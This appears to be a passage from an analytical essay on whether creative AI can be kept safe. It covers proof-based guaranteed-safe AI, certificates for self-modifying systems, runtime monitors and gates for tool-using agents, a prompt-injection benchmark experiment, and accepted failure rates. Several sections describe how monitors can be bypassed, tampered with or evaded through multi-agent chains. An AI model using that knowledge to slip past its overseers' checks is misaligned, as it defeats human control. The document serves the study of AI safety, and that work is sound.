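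This holds because a procedure that decides membership of A can serve as the gatekeeper, and any successful gatekeeper decides membership of the set it admits. If O includes every safe program, A must equal P, which is impossible when "safe" means "never prints X". But if O contains only two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise them from their text, and all of them are safe.

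The theorem adds little to the definitions, but it shows that the practical question is whether people can do what they need using only programs that a checker can recognise as safe. They probably can for a payroll system. The question is harder for a creative system that writes its own programs, because nobody can list in advance which programs it will need.

Pérez-Acle also measured how many safe machines a crude check rejects, using model machines with three, four or five states. The check admits a machine only if its description contains no forbidden operation, even in a part that never runs. It never admitted an unsafe machine. Of the 2,744 machines with three states, 1,850 are safe, and the check admitted 71.9% of those. Of the 5,153,632 machines with five states, it admitted only 47.3% of the safe ones, probably because a larger machine has more places for a forbidden operation that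 never runs. A similar check for confidentiality, which admits only machines that publish nothing, did worse, and its admission rate fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

This decline comes from not examining what the machines do. Undecidability doesn't explain it, because machines with so few states can be checked exactly. When Pérez-Acle applied more careful methods to his 483,641 short programs, he could determine whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases, with no errors. We can't tell from either result how many safe programs a good checker would reject in real software.

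### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend these methods to AI, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". They argue that the developers of a dangerous system should have to show that it is safe, and that tests alone can't do this. ChatGPT's makers evaluated it for months, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This supports theory over trial and error, but engineers made bridges safer without proving that any bridge will never fall.

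A guaranteed safe system has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
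|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No measurable assurance | Automated search for inputs that make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

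Their "guarantee" can be either a proof that something never happens or a proven upper limit on the probability of a breach.

Nobody needs to understand how the AI arrived at an output if the verifier can show that the output meets the specification. This is the approach's most promising feature for creative systems, because a simple program can check the proof that comes with a design even if nobody can interpret the network that invented it. Dalrymple and colleagues say a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

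Tegmark and Omohundro would build such checkers into the world's infrastructure. Computer chips would run only proof-carrying code. Devices such as drones and laboratory robots would contain secure hardware that checks each action against a formal rule before allowing it. They call this a provable contract. In one of their examples, terrorists want an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make its DNA and drones to spread it. The design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage.

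They say it would be "provably physically impossible" for a system to break such a contract. This is too strong, because a proof about a device relies on descriptions of the device and the physical laws that govern it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present theories are very accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. This seems right for a lock or a computer chip, where faulty hardware is a more realistic worry than new physics.

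Tegmark and Omohundro expected the hard part to be producing code and proofs quickly enough, and progress on this has been rapid. They report that one AI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in a library of formal mathematics in 2020, and another proved 82.6% in 2022. OpenAI's 2026 results extend this progress from known theorems to open problems. For software, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* tests AI agents that search for proofs about programs, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make formal verification practical on a large scale, though verification could not remove every risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety by design as a research topic. These are mostly plans and tools rather than finished systems.

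As proofs become easier to produce, it becomes more important to check what they prove. The mismatch between OpenAI's paper on fluid motion and its Lean proof is a warning. A computer can confirm that each step of a proof is valid, but people have to check that the conclusion is the one they wanted.

### The specification of harm

Suppose engineers want a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who receives it and on what happens afterwards, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider asking only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but proving this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

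A measurable substitute for harm is also subject to Goodhart's law, which means that it may stop tracking harm once a system tries to improve its score. For example, a company that judges its chatbot by the number of complaints may end up with a chatbot that makes complaining difficult. A more inventive system is likely to find more such loopholes.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds that human values conflict and change over time, and that AI systems may change them too. Even a specification that everyone accepted today could be wrong in twenty years. The paper accepts that a narrow target, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, can be specified explicitly.

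Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal goal too. That is fair when comparing approaches, but it doesn't supply a specification. Their better answer is to begin with narrow tasks. One can define a safe journey for a self-driving car without defining what it means to recognise every object correctly. They also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

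The synthesiser also shows the limit of narrow specifications. A list of known pathogens doesn't cover one that a creative system has just invented. Any list of forbidden ideas has the same problem, as MacIntyre's example of the wheel shows. The synthesiser's owners could instead permit only sequences they know to be harmless. That would make the machine safer, but it would refuse most of the new sequences that researchers want.

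### The accuracy of the world model

A proof about a world model protects nobody if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose that the system runs for n steps and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved the system safe in the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)^n.

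If ε is one in a million, this comes to 99.9% over a thousand steps but only about 37% over a million. The real probability may be higher, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm. To guarantee 99% over a million steps, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million, and such a low figure would need evidence. Past accuracy is weak evidence when a system creates situations nobody has seen before.

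Some errors concern facts that are not yet known. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company improve a protein interaction. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, but a new pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction may appear later, and the same knowledge could then help someone do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous to people, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

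People are even harder to model than cells. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the world model must cover social and mental life, and that it must consist of explicit rules or conventional software, because nobody can prove enough about a neural network. These requirements are hard to meet together, since social life is one of the hardest subjects to reduce to rules. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) instead proposes learning the model from experience and measuring how far the simplified model departs from the original.

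Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, to avoid predicting people, the model can include a set of things that a person might do. The proof must then hold for all of them. This is another conservative check, and the set has to be chosen carefully. If pedestrians in the model may jump in front of a car at any moment, no moving car will pass the check, but if they always wait at the kerb, the proof won't cover real pedestrians who don't wait.

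Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI could find one harmful plan with a model that is far too patchy to rule out all the others, which a safety proof would have to do.

### The size of learned networks

Großmann cites results showing that even simple facts about neural networks are hard to prove. For a common type, whose units replace every negative number with zero, verifying simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For one idealised class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann acknowledges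 that these are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by not deploying the network. Engineers would use it to discover knowledge and algorithms, then translate these into ordinary code with a proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates the limits of translation with the example of a physicist who could write down an algorithm she has discovered for steering a rocket, but not the one she uses to recognise her mother. If a creative system's ability to have good ideas is like her ability to recognise her mother, the translated code will contain the system's past discoveries but not its ability to make more.

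Engineers can leave the network as it is and verify only its outputs. This works well for software and circuit designs, which can come with a proof. It works less well for conversations, because nobody has an exact specification of a harmless conversation.

### Systems that change themselves

A certificate applies to one version of a program, and a creative system may rewrite itself. The 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, argues that no certificate can, in general, remain valid through such rewriting. Let Φ be a rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. Φ preserves a program's status if the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to this property and proves that, for many rules Φ, no test can determine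 for every program whether Φ preserves its status.

His proof assumes that a program with no output counts as unsafe, which doesn't fit a prohibition such as "never prints X". But the same reasoning works for prohibitions if Φ always treats programs alike when they compute the same function, and if it changes the status of some programs but not of others.

He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow, because the theorem again concerns a test that must work for every program. A particular program could keep rewriting its earlier steps but never alter its last step, which doubles a whole number. What it computes might keep changing forever, yet every version would provably output only even numbers.

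Gumbau Mezquita also argues against Melo and colleagues that checking one finite machine proves nothing about the machines it may turn into, and that no procedure can certify a property across all finite configurations. But engineers need a proof only for the versions the system can reach. He accepts that his theorem may not apply if engineers restrict the permitted changes, which would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement.

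One way to restrict the changes is to accept only those that carry a proof:

1. Engineers prove that the first version is safe.
2. When the system proposes a new version, it attaches a proof that the new version is safe.
3. A fixed checker installs the new version if the proof is valid. Otherwise, the old version stays in place.

Every version that the checker installs is then safe, provided that the checker is sound and that no version can tamper with it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a similar arrangement, in which "meta-contracts" control changes to the other provable contracts. The system can revise all its ideas, including its opinion of the checker, but it cannot alter the checker itself. This also answers the suggestion that a thinker could revise any rule on which a proof depends.

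Gumbau Mezquita argues that if one AGI supervises another, the supervisor needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. A proof checker avoids much of this problem because it doesn't have to be intelligent or change itself. It only has to confirm that each step of a proof follows the rules, so its code can be only a few hundred lines long, which people can examine.

Checking each new version has considerable drawbacks. The system has to wait while the checker works, or the new version will act for a time without a certificate. The checker will also reject infinitely many safe changes, like every sound checker of a prohibition. Gumbau Mezquita regards the lack of a general guarantee for this step as a remaining logical failure, but a rejection leaves a safe version running, so the system loses only an improvement. The lost improvements may be the most original ones, since a radically new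 design is likely to be the hardest to prove safe, and in the worst case the system never improves again.

The system also can't use a proof to get a more powerful checker approved. Suppose it proposes a new checker that accepts everything the old one accepts and also uses stronger axioms. To approve the replacement, the old checker would need a proof that the stronger axioms never lead to a false certificate. Such a proof would imply that the old checker's axioms are consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. People would have to decide whether to trust the new checker, based on assumptions that the old one can't confirm.

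## Limiting what a system does without foreseeing what it thinks

A runtime monitor checks each action a system tries to take and blocks forbidden ones before they take effect. It has to assess only the next action, whereas a proof that a program is safe has to cover everything the program might ever do. A monitor can therefore restrict what a creative system does even if nobody can predict what it thinks. Bank software does something similar when it refuses any transfer above a clerk's limit, regardless of the clerk's intentions.

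Deutsch's argument concerns what a program may think, so even if it is sound, it doesn't count against this approach. But the approach works only if someone describes the forbidden actions in terms a machine can recognise, and the system has no way of acting that bypasses the monitor.

### A monitor for one secret file

Suppose a company wants a program never to send data after reading a secret file. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a monitor for this rule. The monitor has two states, "not read" and "read", and starts in the first. It looks up each of the program's steps in a table before the program takes it.

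| State | Step the program is about to take | Monitor's response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not read | Read the secret file | Allow | Read |
| Not read | Anything else, including sending data | Allow | Not read |
| Read | Send data | Stop the program | None |
| Read | Anything else | Allow | Read |

A run might go like this:

1. The program asks to send a progress report. The state is "not read", so the monitor allows it.
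2. The program asks to read the secret file. The monitor allows this too, and changes its state to "read".
3. The program calculates for an hour. The monitor allows every step and stays in the same state.
4. The program asks to send a message. The monitor stops the program before the message leaves.

This works because the monitor enters the state "read" the first time the program reads the file, never leaves that state, and allows no sending while in it. The proof doesn't depend on how the program works, so it covers programs that nobody understands and programs that nobody has written yet.

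A monitor that blocks X works even on the Goldbach program, which prints X if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. X never gets out, whether or not the conjecture is true. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) explains why undecidability doesn't prevent this. A monitor can wait until a program is about to perform a prohibited action, so it doesn't have to predict whether the program ever will. But the company can never switch the monitor off, because a clean record doesn't rule out a later breach.

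The monitor is also conservative, because once the program has read the file, it can't send any message, even a harmless "good morning". The proof assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and can stop the program, and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a computer may offer many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all.

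### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider also asked which rules any monitor of this kind could enforce. A monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. An enforceable rule therefore has to meet three conditions:

1. Whether a run of the program breaks the rule depends on that run alone.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can put it right.
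3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Write s for a run and s[i] for its first i steps. The second and third conditions together mean that

s breaks the rule if and only if some s[i] breaks it,

so a monitor can check each s[i] as the run proceeds. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which means that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

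Confidentiality does not meet the first condition. Suppose a program reads a file of salaries and then prints "done". Whether this reveals anything depends on what the program would have printed if the salaries had been different, but a monitor observes only one run. Monitors can still protect secrets by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything after reading the file.

Monitors are easy to combine. A program that runs under two of them follows both rules, even if the rules conflict, so a company can add a new rule without redesigning the old ones. Conflicting rules may, however, leave the program able to do very little.

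### Rules that require something to happen

A monitor can't enforce the rule that every customer eventually gets an answer, because no delay is long enough to prove the rule has been broken, and stopping the program would prevent the answer from ever coming.

Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller may then do nothing. A deadline doesn't guarantee the service either. "Answer within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since a finite record can show a breach, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. A monitor can enforce "Answer within 1,000 steps" by halting the program at step 999, which satisfies the rule but leaves the customer without an answer.

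Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining Liveness* that every property of a program's runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "answer every customer without revealing a password" combines a ban on revealing passwords (safety) with a duty to answer (liveness). A monitor can enforce the ban, but ensuring that customers get answers requires another method, such as writing a better program.

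Pérez-Acle finds the same mixture in Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A monitor that can only stop actions might keep a robot from hitting someone, but it can't make the robot pull a drowning person out of a river.

### Breaches that a monitor notices too late

Hamlen and colleagues found that Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to enforce a rule. One reason is that the monitor's own response may break the rule. A monitor that can only stop programs can't enforce a rule that a program must never stop, even though that rule meets the conditions.

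Timing is a more serious problem. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. A program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another, and then the first program uses it again. The monitor can detect this breach, but by then two programs have the resource. To prevent the overlap, the monitor would have had to determine, when the first program signalled, whether it would ever use the resource again, and no general procedure can do that. Hamlen and colleagues therefore say that a mechanism enforces a rule only if the program and the mechanism together obey it.

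Changing a program before it runs can enforce some rules that monitoring it cannot. Suppose a program must behave exactly as if a secret file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with what the program would have done without the file. But an engineer can alter the program so that every directory listing it receives leaves out the file. If the program has no other way to learn of the file, it can't react to it, so the engineer doesn't need to foresee what the program would have done with the information.

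### Gates for AI agents that use tools

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents, which are language models that send email, move money and edit files by calling software tools. A gate must allow, block or replace each call the agent proposes. It acts before the call takes effect, because many calls can't be undone.

Ray wants a gate never to let a forbidden series of actions through, and never to interfere with a series that obeys the rule. A gate can do both exactly when the rule is a safety property that can be obeyed and the gate can always tell whether the next action would break it. Consider a limit on how much an assistant may pay one person in a day. The gate keeps a running total t for each person and day, and allows a payment v only if

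t + v ≤ c,

where c is the limit. The gate can also enforce a rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user withdraws permission.

Ray's gate can't enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an assistant that was about to confirm. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the assistant issued the confirmation and then carry out both, but Ray's gate has to decide at once.

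Even questions about a gate's rules can be undecidable. Ray proves that if the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, no procedure can determine for every set of rules whether that set would ever block anything. Such a procedure exists for simpler rules, including payment limits and withdrawn permissions, but it may be slow.

The hardest of Ray's examples is a rule against emailing personal information to people who are not on an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether a message contains personal information takes judgement. The gate has to rely on a judge, usually another language model, which makes mistakes. Suppose that at each of H steps the agent proposes a forbidden call with probability q, and that the judge misses a fraction β of these. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one forbidden call gets through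 is

1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

With q at 10% and β at 5%, this probability is about 10% over 20 steps and 63% over 200. A stricter judge will miss fewer forbidden calls but block more harmless ones.

Ray measured this trade-off by having 23 judges score 132 short descriptions, 97 of ordinary tasks and 35 of attackers' goals. When Ray set each judge's threshold to certify a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge had to block everything. The small sample probably explains this, since half of the 35 attackers' goals is too few to certify a rate that low, even for a judge that misses none. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges still blocked 78% of the descriptions of ordinary tasks.

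In a second experiment, Ray ran an agent on a benchmark 949 times under each of three conditions. The benchmark tests whether instructions planted in the material an agent reads can make it do something its user did not want.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

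The strict gate clearly reduced successful attacks, but the agent also completed considerably fewer tasks. The lenient gate's apparent effect on attacks may be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but five succeeded only with it. Blocking a call changes what the agent tries next, so records of an agent without a gate are not enough to predict how it will behave with one. This is likely to matter more for a creative system, which may find a way of doing the task that nobody thought to forbid.

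### Harm as an event that a monitor can recognise

The rule "Never send data after reading the file" works because reading and sending are events inside a computer, but harm usually happens outside it. An email with a false medical claim goes through the same tool as a birthday greeting, and any injury comes later.

Existing services can limit which tools an agent may use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that these limits don't establish whether a particular call is part of the user's task. For example, permission to send email lets an assistant send a contract to the wrong client as well as the right one. Newer systems also check the details of each call, such as the recipient, but someone still has to specify which details are acceptable for which task.

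Automatic filters that try to recognise harmful content directly also have limits. Großmann cites proofs that, for some language models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful from harmless material.

A monitor that permits only actions on an approved list doesn't need to detect harm. This suits a machine that dispenses a few known medicines, but it would let a laboratory do little that was new. A DNA synthesiser restricted to sequences known to be harmless would have the same limitation.

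### Harmless steps that add up to harm

An agent's job may include reading confidential files and sending email, but sending an email after reading a confidential file may leak it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that evaluates each call in light of earlier ones. It can block a network connection after the agent has read sensitive data, even though it permits either step alone. The two-state monitor does the same on a smaller scale.

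*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes a more general method. Every resource has one of four labels: public, internal, confidential or restricted. The session takes on the highest label of anything the agent has read, so its label can rise but never fall. Before each call, the system checks whether the call is acceptable at that label. The method works without a list of dangerous sequences. Its drawback is that reading one restricted document, even an irrelevant one, can prevent the agent from publishing anything for the rest of the session.

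Both methods work only if the monitor sees the whole chain. One agent might save a summary of the file in a shared folder, and another might later send that summary. Unless the summary inherits the file's label, neither agent's monitor will detect a problem. Someone also has to know what kind of combination is dangerous. A monitor can add up payments because people know that many small thefts make a large one, but it can't check for a dangerous reaction between two chemicals if nobody knows they react.

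### Judging an idea that nobody has had before

These difficulties are worst when the output is itself an idea. A monitor can block an idea from being expressed, but first something has to judge whether the idea is dangerous. A list of known dangers doesn't cover new ideas, so the judgment has to be generalised from past examples. This might catch a new poison that resembles an old one, but past examples will help less the more original the idea is.

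Even a perfect reader may lack the facts needed to foresee harm. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, in 2000. A reviewer would have had little reason to object, even if Transformers later contributed to serious harm. Like the service that lends a resource it can't take back, the reviewer can't undo publication, and evidence of harm may appear only afterwards.

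A monitor can hold back every output until a person approves it, which avoids relying on an automatic judge. "Nothing leaves the machine without approval" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it exactly. This guarantees that someone will consider each idea, but not that they will judge it correctly. It also slows the system to the speed of its readers, a serious drawback when a machine produces hundreds of mathematical papers that experts struggle to follow.

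### Whether limits make a system less creative

Deutsch claims that the more people force someone's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel", the worse it copes with unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is the long stagnation of prehistory, which he blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas. Small, scattered populations could also explain it. Deutsch accepts that population matters but denies that it has ever been the biggest factor, noting that ancient Athens achieved more than far larger societies. The example supports him, but one city can't show how much of prehistoric stagnation came from suppression, and he offers no measurements.

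Deutsch's claim is also about controlling thoughts and goals, whereas a monitor only blocks certain actions. AlphaGo and OpenAI's mathematics system both produced new ideas within limits people had set, though Deutsch would reply that neither system thinks.

However, limiting what a system does can also limit how well it thinks. According to Deutsch, thinkers improve their guesses by criticising them, and an experiment is one of the best forms of criticism. A chemist who is not allowed to run experiments will keep many mistaken ideas that testing would have corrected. Limits on action are therefore most likely to harm creativity when they prevent a system from testing its ideas. Access to a simulation or an isolated laboratory might preserve much of this ability.

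*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) illustrates the conflict between creativity and control by comparing two societies that want to develop a certain technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell each other. The first society might spread knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons, while the second would probably make little progress. The paper concludes that nobody knows exactly how to get the most benefit from open-ended AI systems at the least risk. The comparison leaves out a third society, closer to what supporters of runtime monitors have in mind, where scientists choose their own subjects and share most results but may not build weapons.

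Ecoffet and colleagues make a stronger argument about systems that search without a fixed goal. The designers of such systems influence the result only indirectly, by setting conditions that they hope will produce something good. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues value this independence because people have used it to pursue knowledge and justice, but it also means that a designer can't count on a system to keep the aims its training rewarded. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance that works early on may stop working as the system changes. A monitor doesn't depend on the system's aims, but its rules can also become outdated, for example if the system invents a new way to communicate.

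Ray's experiment gives some idea of how much limits hinder an agent in practice. The strict gate reduced the share of completed tasks by more than a quarter. Much of this drop probably came from a judge that blocked harmless calls rather than from the rule itself. The tasks came from a fixed benchmark, so the result measures how well an agent does assigned work and is weak evidence about originality.

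Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people have rated highly, so it changes what the model proposes, while a monitor only blocks some proposals. If raters favour familiar answers, the model may learn to avoid unusual ones even when they are harmless. Researchers can test for this by giving the model the same prompts many times before and after the training and comparing how much its answers differ. They also need to judge the answers' quality, because a simple count of different answers would not distinguish a model that has stopped producing nonsense from one that has stopped suggesting unusual remedies that would have worked. Boden defines creative ideas as valuable as well as new, so only the second model has become less creative.

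## Whether safety requires a guarantee

A judge that reads a creative system's output will sometimes pass something harmful, and nobody has specified harm exactly enough to prove that a general-purpose system is safe. How much this matters depends on how much risk people can accept. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks a superintelligence would have to be perfectly safe forever, which he considers impossible. Safety engineers accept failures if they are rare enough. Deutsch compares AGIs to people, whose safety nobody can guarantee.

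### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. He said it would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however much the system improves itself and whoever attacks it. He had made the same point in 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), saying that people would have to write the most complex program ever, get it right on the first attempt, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

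The best case for Yampolskiy's view rests on two differences between a superintelligence and ordinary software. A bank can replace a stolen credit card number, but a superintelligence could cause human extinction, which can't be reversed. A superintelligence would also keep changing, so a record of safe behavior would be little evidence that its next version is safe. Yampolskiy accepts that defenders can keep up for a while but doubts that they can do so indefinitely, because they have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weakness.

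He also argues that creativity makes testing much harder. The makers of a flight-booking program can check that it never chooses a departure after the date the passenger needs to arrive. Nobody can list similar checks for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent.

The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than the rest of the argument. A perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, but no known law requires every complex system to fail eventually. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions guests expressed on Fridman's podcast. It found that Yampolskiy's argument depends on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. This is probably true, but most bugs don't cause disasters. Control requires only the absence of disastrous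 failures, which is a much weaker condition than the absence of all bugs.

Yampolskiy's paper, *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses can be verified and is completely safe. It deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. It also quotes a good objection from Yudkowsky that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that," and the history of software bugs supports only the second.

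The paper concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe, and that where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yampolskiy therefore wants to ban general superintelligence permanently but keep narrow systems that solve particular problems, such as curing a disease.

### Failure rates that engineers accept

Civil aviation has no guarantee against crashes. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American standards since 1988 have held that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Less serious failures are allowed to be more common. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European rules for one class of vertical take-off aircraft use the same limit for catastrophic failures but allow a minor failure once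 every thousand flight-hours.

Suppose a fleet flies ten million hours a year and has catastrophic failures at exactly the permitted rate. It has about a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure each year, and about a 37% chance of going a century without one. Airlines and passengers accept this risk because a crash, though terrible, doesn't end aviation, and investigators can learn from it.

British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. British safety regulation also requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In practice, they have to keep reducing a risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

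*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends keeping the risk from advanced AI as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This avoids a problem with the usual calculation, in which engineers multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. The severity of human extinction may seem infinite, and any probability above zero then gives an infinite result, so a risk of one in a billion looks as bad as one in two. Under ALARP, engineers instead consider what else they could do to lower the risk. They still need an upper limit on acceptable risk, since the lowest practicable risk of some projects may be far too high.

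Economists have tried to work out what that limit should be. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who can speed up economic growth by accepting some risk of extinction. The planner accepts very little risk, however fast the growth, if extra consumption quickly loses its value as people get richer, but much more if it loses value slowly, in which case faster growth raises the acceptable risk further. So part of the disagreement about acceptable risk is about how much people would benefit from becoming very rich.

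AI companies mostly don't state a limit of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they usually set thresholds for what a system can do, and add precautions when it reaches one. Capabilities are only a proxy for the probability and severity of harm. Many companies also assess how much risk a system adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. If each company compares its new system with the riskiest one already on the market, every release may add little risk by this measure while the overall risk keeps rising.

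*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers shouldn't choose the acceptable failure rate, and that no major jurisdiction has yet set one for high-risk AI. It calls for a public process like the one that produced the aviation standard. In an interview with NDTV, the AI researcher Stuart Russell similarly asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Regulators will find this harder than aviation regulators did, because many uses of AI have no accident record.

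### Deutsch's comparison with people

Deutsch compares fear of rogue AGIs with the old fear that rebellious young people will abandon their culture's values, but he doesn't discuss failure rates. Parents have no proof that a child will never become a murderer, and don't ask for one. Deutsch thinks an open society avoids disaster by giving all people, human or artificial, full rights and membership of the culture. He also thinks most people keep promises and obey the law mainly because they are moral agents, rather than because they fear punishment.

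If this is right, demanding a guarantee from an AGI would be pointless and unjust. But the comparison with humans shows only that societies can survive without guarantees from their members when each member can do limited harm. Deutsch himself says that the existential dangers come from weapons in the hands of civilisation's enemies. Yampolskiy agrees that nobody has ever made a safe human, but says that humans have roughly equal power, so a group can control an individual. Deutsch answers this kind of worry by predicting that the technology that speeds up AGIs will also speed up human thought. The comparison fails during any period when that prediction is false.

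### The sum of risks over time

A perfect record and zero risk are different things, and simple arithmetic shows how they are related. Write h₁ for the chance of failure in the first year, h₂ for the chance in the second year if there has been no failure yet, and so on. The chance of getting through n years without a failure is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

If the risk of failure is a constant 1% a year, the chance of having had no failure is about 37% after a century and 0.004% after a thousand years, and it tends to zero. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of never failing is about 98%, even over an infinite future, because the yearly risks add up to only 2%, though some risk remains every year.

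What matters is whether the yearly risks have a finite total. The chance of ever failing can't be more than the sum of the yearly risks, so a total of 2% leaves at least a 98% chance of success. If the total is finite but more than 100%, the same reasoning applies from some later year, when the risks still to come add up to less than 100%. In the other direction, 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), so the chance of getting through n years is at most

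e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).

If the sum grows without limit, this tends to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the same condition for civilisation in *Existential Risk and Growth*, where long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite.

Risk may therefore fall too slowly to keep the chance of long-term survival above zero. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives the example of successive dangers with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first n of them is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. The next table compares three risk paths that start at 1%.

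| Yearly risk | No failure in 10 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 97% | 95% | 93% | 0% |
| Halves every year | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The middle row shows why it is risky to rely on the last column. On that path failure is eventually certain, but the chance of success would take about 10^30 years to fall to a half. Most people would gladly accept this. Humanity has never had a guarantee of lasting forever either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the probability of natural disasters causing our extinction is below one in 870,000 per year. If it were exactly that every year, we would have about a 32% chance of lasting a million years.

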